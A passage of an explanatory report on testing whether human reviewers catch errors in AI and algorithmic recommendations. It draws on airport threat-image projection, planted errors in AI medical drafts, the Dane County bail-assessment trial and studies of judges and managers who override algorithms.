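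| Estimate a 40% catch rate to within 5 points | 369 seeded errors |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between catch rates of 40% and 60% | 97 seeded errors for each officer |
| Estimate a 2.2% mistaken-override rate to within 2 points | About 210 right recommendations |

Results from a smaller test can be misleading. If an officer catches 4 of 10 seeded errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. An office that can't seed 92 errors for each officer could spread about 100 across a team of ten, but should then use the result to judge the review process, not individuals.

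### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports have the longest experience with seeded tests. In *threat image projection*, the X-ray system adds an image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added the item. If it had, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold.

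Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first measured the *reliability* of the scores, which is the share of the variation that reflects real differences between screeners instead of chance. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the individual.

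The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows with the length of a test. If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long has reliability

kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r].

Doubling 100 tests to 200 would therefore raise reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82. The formula fitted the airport's data well.

The tests became less informative over time. In the first half-year, 93 tests were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but by the eighth half-year the airport needed 189. Average detection had risen above 90%, which left good screeners little room to score above the average. Screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy images when the average approaches 90%, and an office should do the same with easy seeded errors.

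The scores also predicted how well screeners found real prohibited items. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry such items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79% of them. The odds of finding an item were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on fictional threats. However, screeners detected a larger share of fictional threats than of real items, so the scores are better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they miss.

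One reason is that the system often places fictional threats in simple bags. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 such images. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at a different angle from everything around it, but looking artificial raised the detection rate by only about 1 percentage point. The contents of the bag mattered more, since detection was about 10 points lower when the researchers left out simple bags. Similarly, an income error planted in a three-page file is easier to find than the same error among 60 pages of bank statements.

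Another weakness of the airport's system was that it did not record how often screeners wrongly suspected a harmless bag. Buser and colleagues therefore could not calculate discrimination or criterion, and some screeners may have scored well just by raising more alarms. To avoid this problem, a test of reviewers needs to include correct recommendations as well as wrong ones.

These screeners also searched for threats themselves, without a machine's recommendation. Maguire and Dunn studied a setting closer to human review of AI recommendations. They evaluated projected threats in checked baggage scanned by the CTX 5000, which detects explosives automatically. But airport data are mainly evidence about how to run seeded tests, and they can't show how often people catch a model's errors.

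### Planted errors in AI output

Researchers have planted errors in AI output in several experiments. The PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes one in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not correct the errors adequately, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Yet 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe. The experiment was a simulation with only four errors, so it is weak evidence about any particular clinic.

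People may also treat an error differently depending on who they think made it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports a randomised experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers saw an unfairly harsh grade. They were significantly less likely to correct it when they believed an AI system, rather than another person, had made the mistake. A seeded error should therefore carry the same label as the model's ordinary recommendations. If officers think a colleague wrote it, the test may overstate how well they check the model.

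There is still no good evidence from seeding errors into a working review queue. The closest examples from outside the laboratory are the medical labelling platform, where people did not review AI recommendations, and the test of a coding agent's dangerous commands, which measured only catch rates.

### Why test results can mislead

Seeded errors may be easier to catch than real ones, as at the airport. An office can check this by having a second officer redo a random sample of ordinary claims without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. If officers catch 70% of seeded errors but only 40% of the errors that turn up in this sample, the seeded ones are too easy.

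Officers may also behave differently because they know tests exist. Some extra care is welcome, but it may last only as long as the tests continue. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills can make staff anxious, push them towards unmonitored AI tools or lead them to reject good advice. They suggest a simple warning when someone first fails, and training only if the problem continues.

Feedback can also make reviewers less careful. Buser and colleagues note that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fictional threat. An officer who queried a real claim and immediately saw "this is not a test" might relax in the same way. The office should tell officers which claims were tests after they decide them, and send no message about real claims.

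The answer key can also be wrong. Suppose that 18 of the 900 recommendations marked as right in the earlier example were actually wrong. Reviewer A would probably override about 7 of them, and the office would count those correct overrides as mistakes, raising A's apparent mistaken-override rate from 2.2% to about 3%. Before counting an override as mistaken, the office should have someone who doesn't know which answer came from the model check the claim again.

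Some claims have no clear answer, or get one only after a long appeal. Leaving them out makes the test fairer, but it also removes many of the hardest decisions. A high catch rate on settled claims is therefore no guarantee of good judgement on disputed ones. (With real claims, there is the further problem that an office may learn the outcome for only some decisions.)

### Warning signs between tests

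Time per case is easy to log, and measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct decisions. A review too short for the officer to have read the file is a clear warning sign, but a long review is weak evidence of care, because the officer may have spent some of that time on the phone.

The office can also track each officer's override rate over time. Suppose an officer reviews 500 claims a month and normally overrides 6%, or 30. The monthly number would usually vary by chance between about 20 and 40, so a fall to 10 is worth investigating. If every officer's rate fell in the month after a software update, the model may have improved. If only one officer's rate fell and the office assigns claims at random, that officer has probably started reviewing claims differently.

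Attention can also drift within a single shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of projected threats in which screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. An office could therefore compare officers' catch rates early and late in a session, pooling results across the team to get enough seeded errors.

A sudden change in an officer's review speed or override rate is a reason to add more seeded errors or have a second officer reread some of the claims. It doesn't prove that the officer has stopped checking. Officers could easily meet a target for either figure by waiting longer or overriding at random.

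## Judging whether overrides improve decisions

To judge whether overrides improve decisions on real claims, an office must find out how those claims turned out, but it can often do so for only one of the two possible decisions. If an officer overrides a recommendation to refuse a claim and pays it, a later audit can show whether the claimant qualified. If the officer refuses the claim, the claimant may give up, and nobody learns whether the refusal was right. Similarly, a court can see whether a released defendant misses a court date, but not whether a detained defendant would have missed one. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*.

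If an office scored only the overrides it could check, it would find mistaken approvals but hardly any mistaken refusals, so officers who wanted a good score would learn to refuse.

### Working around missing outcomes

One remedy is to show the recommendation on a randomly chosen share of the cases, such as half, and hide it on the rest.

| Per 1,000 claims | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
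| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved, and the audit agrees | 700 | 720 |
| Approved, but the claimant did not qualify | 60 | 50 |
| Refused, correct answer unknown | 240 | 230 |

Because chance decided which claims went into which group, both groups should contain about the same number of people who qualify. Officers who saw the recommendation approved 20 more of them, so they must have wrongly refused 20 fewer. They also made 10 fewer mistaken approvals. In general,

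change in errors = change in wrong approvals − change in right approvals,

which here is −10 − 20, or 30 fewer errors per 1,000 claims. The office knows this without knowing how many people it wrongly refused in either group.

The missing outcomes make the comparison less precise. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the office would need about 5,900 claims in each group. If it knew every outcome, and wrong refusals had fallen from 60 to 40, it would need only about 1,600 in each group.

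This experiment can't directly show how the model would do alone, because a person decides every case. The office can still calculate *bounds*, the best and worst results consistent with what it knows. Suppose that in the first group the model would have refused 90 claims that officers approved, and the audit found that 75 of those claimants qualified. Following the model on these claims would add 75 errors and remove 15. The model would also have approved 40 claims that officers refused. Following it on those would remove 40 errors if all the claimants qualified and add 40 if none did. Overall, the model alone would make between 20 and 100 more errors than the officers, so it would be worse even in the best case. With more unknown outcomes, the range could easily include zero, and the office couldn't tell whether the model or the officers made fewer errors.

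When cases are assigned at random, another method is to compare strict and lenient decision-makers. Suppose one officer approves 70% of claims and 8% of those approvals are wrong, a second approves 80% with 9% wrong, and a third approves 90% with 10% wrong. Extending this trend in a straight line suggests that an officer who approved every claim would be wrong 11% of the time, so about 11 of every 100 claimants don't qualify. For every 100 claims, the strictest officer approved 5.6 of those 11 and must have refused the other 5.4, so about 25 of that officer's 30 refusals were mistaken. The method's weakness is that it assumes the trend stays linear beyond the most lenient officer.

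A benefits office can also have a senior officer fully investigate a random sample of refusals, because a claimant's eligibility doesn't depend on the original decision. A court can't do the same for detained defendants, because no investigation can establish whether they would have come to court if released.

### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomised whether judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a risk assessment at a defendant's first hearing. The judge had to choose between cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to be released, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. (According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, the decision-makers were court commissioners, who did not have to follow the tool.)

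The tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), is a simple scoring formula based on age and criminal history. It rates the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, and another formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. The percentages below are calculated from the case counts in the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

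| | PSA hidden (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 30% | 24% |
| Signature bond when the PSA recommended cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

Judges who saw the recommendation followed it more often, whether it was for or against cash bail, so the share of defendants given cash bail hardly changed. Their decisions did not become significantly more accurate. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, also found little overall effect.

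A simple comparison of groups this size has a margin of error of roughly 6 or 7 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm, although the researchers describe their estimates as relatively precise. Judges may also have learned how the PSA rates people from the cases that included it and applied this to the cases without it, which would shrink the measured effect. The data are interim and cover about 40% of the cases enrolled. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report for the county.

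Using bounds, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did. Whether that makes it worse overall depends on how one weighs unnecessary bail against releases followed by a new crime or missed court date. For new crimes of any kind, the judges were clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as harmful as a release followed by a crime. The preprint gives thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. Below these thresholds, the comparison is inconclusive.

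With equal weights, judges clearly outperformed the PSA only on violent crime, a narrower result than the abstract's claim that replacing judges with algorithms makes decisions worse. Even that comparison puts the PSA at a disadvantage, because it recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, often for risks other than violent crime, while only 5% of arrestees committed a new violent crime. The researchers also tested Llama 3, a language model now several generations old, and found it was also harsher than the judges.

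### Judges who override

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares strict and lenient bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

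A judge may override the algorithm just to be more lenient, which doesn't show how skilled the judge is. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many people would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. They estimated outcomes for people whom judges had detained by extending the trend from strict to lenient judges, as in the benefits example.

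At the same release rate, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm.

| Share of judges | Estimate | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did worse than the algorithm | 90% | 6 points |
| Did worse than releasing the same share of defendants at random | 69% | 14 points |

The finding that most judges did worse than chance is much less certain than the finding that most did worse than the algorithm. It rests on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, compared with 15.9% of those whom judges released. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of 1 point, so the gap could be due to chance.

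The comparison with the algorithm held up better. When the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and used bounds for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Bounds that ignored the random assignment of judges would have ranged from 0% to 98%, too wide to be useful. Angelova and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2025 with the same main results.

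The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. To see why, the researchers compared a group of likely skilled judges with the rest. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used its inputs in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information.

- Less-skilled judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which was a strong predictor of misconduct. They gave too little weight to warnings that were, such as a pretrial officer's note that the defendant posed a threat.
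- After a judge heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, less-skilled judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the unrelated defendants who came next. Skilled judges did not measurably change.
- In a survey of 28 of the judges, skilled judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic factors such as race.

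Skilled judges were also more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and supervision. If these measures prevented misconduct, they, rather than better predictions, may explain part of the skilled judges' advantage. Years of experience did not predict skill, but former police officers were less likely to be in the skilled group.

The algorithm alone looked worse than judges in Dane County and better than most judges in the other city, but the two analyses tested different things. The Dane County analysis tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood, including their harshness, while Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to each judge's release rate. An algorithm can rank people by risk better than a judge does and still recommend detention too often. In the terms used for reviewers, it can have good discrimination and a badly chosen criterion.

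### Managers who overrule hiring tests

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test produced a recommendation, but managers could hire against it. According to an earlier version of the paper, testing increased the time that new workers stayed in the job by about 15%. But managers who seemed to overrule the test more often ended up with worse hires, even when their applicants were similar.

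The researchers concluded that managers often overruled the test out of bias or error. Outcomes are missing here too, because nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. The study did not randomise which managers overruled the test, so frequent overrulers may have differed in other ways. Length of service is only one measure of a good hire, and a manager might knowingly choose someone who will work well for a year and then leave.

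Among the bail judges, by contrast, skill was not significantly related to how often a judge overrode. An office therefore shouldn't assume that its most frequent overriders are its worst reviewers.

### Whether overrides fall unequally on groups

Overrides can introduce discrimination even if the recommendations are fair. Suppose a model recommends approving similar claims from two groups, and officers override 4% of these recommendations for one group and 9% for the other. Officers then refuse the second group more often, which the overall override rate doesn't show. The gap doesn't prove that officers discriminate, because the model may wrongly recommend approval more often for the second group. To find out, the office has to compare how often overrides are mistaken in each group by investigating a random sample of the refusals.

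*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that Kentucky judges making bail decisions were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk. Albright later found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that a lenient recommendation protects the judge from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. If so, a judge who overrides a harsh recommendation lacks that protection, which could discourage judges from correcting recommendations that are too harsh.

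Blame seems to affect whether judges follow recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate after a shocking case fell by about 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. Yet about a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect of the PSA on racial differences, but they did find signs that it made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated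 as risky.

Reviewers may have legitimate reasons to override recommendations more often for one group than another. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges could see a risk score. They found that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, though this leniency looks like an error if the only aim is to prevent crime. An office has to decide which reasons for an override are legitimate before it scores any overrides.

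People may also follow recommendations selectively. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that 904 participants in a Dutch experiment were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear among 1,345 Dutch civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over discriminatory childcare-benefit investigations had made the civil servants more alert to bias.

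The EDPS's example of hiring and lending with fair or discriminatory AI recommendations comes from an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or discriminatory, so human oversight did not remove the discrimination, much as in the résumé-screening experiment. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not nationality bias, because participants' own preferences still influenced their choices.

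The professionals may have had little chance of noticing the problem, since a biased recommendation can look reasonable on its own. A reviewer can discover that the model rejects women more often than equally qualified men by comparing recommendations across hundreds of applicants, but not by looking at one applicant at a time.

### Narrower discretion or better information

Some of this evidence favours limiting overrides. The bail judges made worse choices than the algorithm on average, and managers who often overruled the hiring test apparently did worse than the test. But the bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. They had few of the advantages of the Allegheny screeners, who heard what callers said and could open the original records. The bail study is therefore stronger evidence against overrides by reviewers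 with little independent information than against overrides in general.

The Dane County trial is evidence against simply making recommendations binding, because that would probably have led to more unnecessary cash bail. An organisation that wants to rely on a model's ranking should first choose its own threshold. The trial also provides little support for giving reviewers more information indiscriminately, since an extra risk score did not measurably improve decisions. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, likewise concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

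The main evidence for better information comes from the skilled 10% of bail judges, who seem to have known which facts outside the algorithm mattered. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching other judges to use those facts, or adding them to the algorithm, but nobody has tested whether the teaching would work.

An office that wants to compromise by letting only its best reviewers override will have trouble identifying them. The judges in the study averaged about 610 cases each, and the researchers still considered most individual estimates too imprecise to rate a particular judge reliably. Few offices will have better data on each reviewer.

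If a model is discriminatory, binding recommendations would prevent reviewers from correcting its bias, and more information about a single applicant wouldn't reveal the pattern of discrimination. The Joint Research Centre's results support testing the model for bias before use, then monitoring both recommendations and overrides by group. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

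A benefits office could limit the reasons for overrides instead of their number. For example, it could let officers override only when they can point to evidence that the model did not use or that the software misread, such as a call to the landlord or the original bank statement. This would rule out overrides based on a hunch about the same file. It would also rule out some correct overrides, such as one by an officer who sees that the model gave an old debt too much weight. None of these studies tested such a rule. The office could test it by applying it to a random half of claims and comparing errors in the two halves, using the same calculation as for hidden and visible recommendations.
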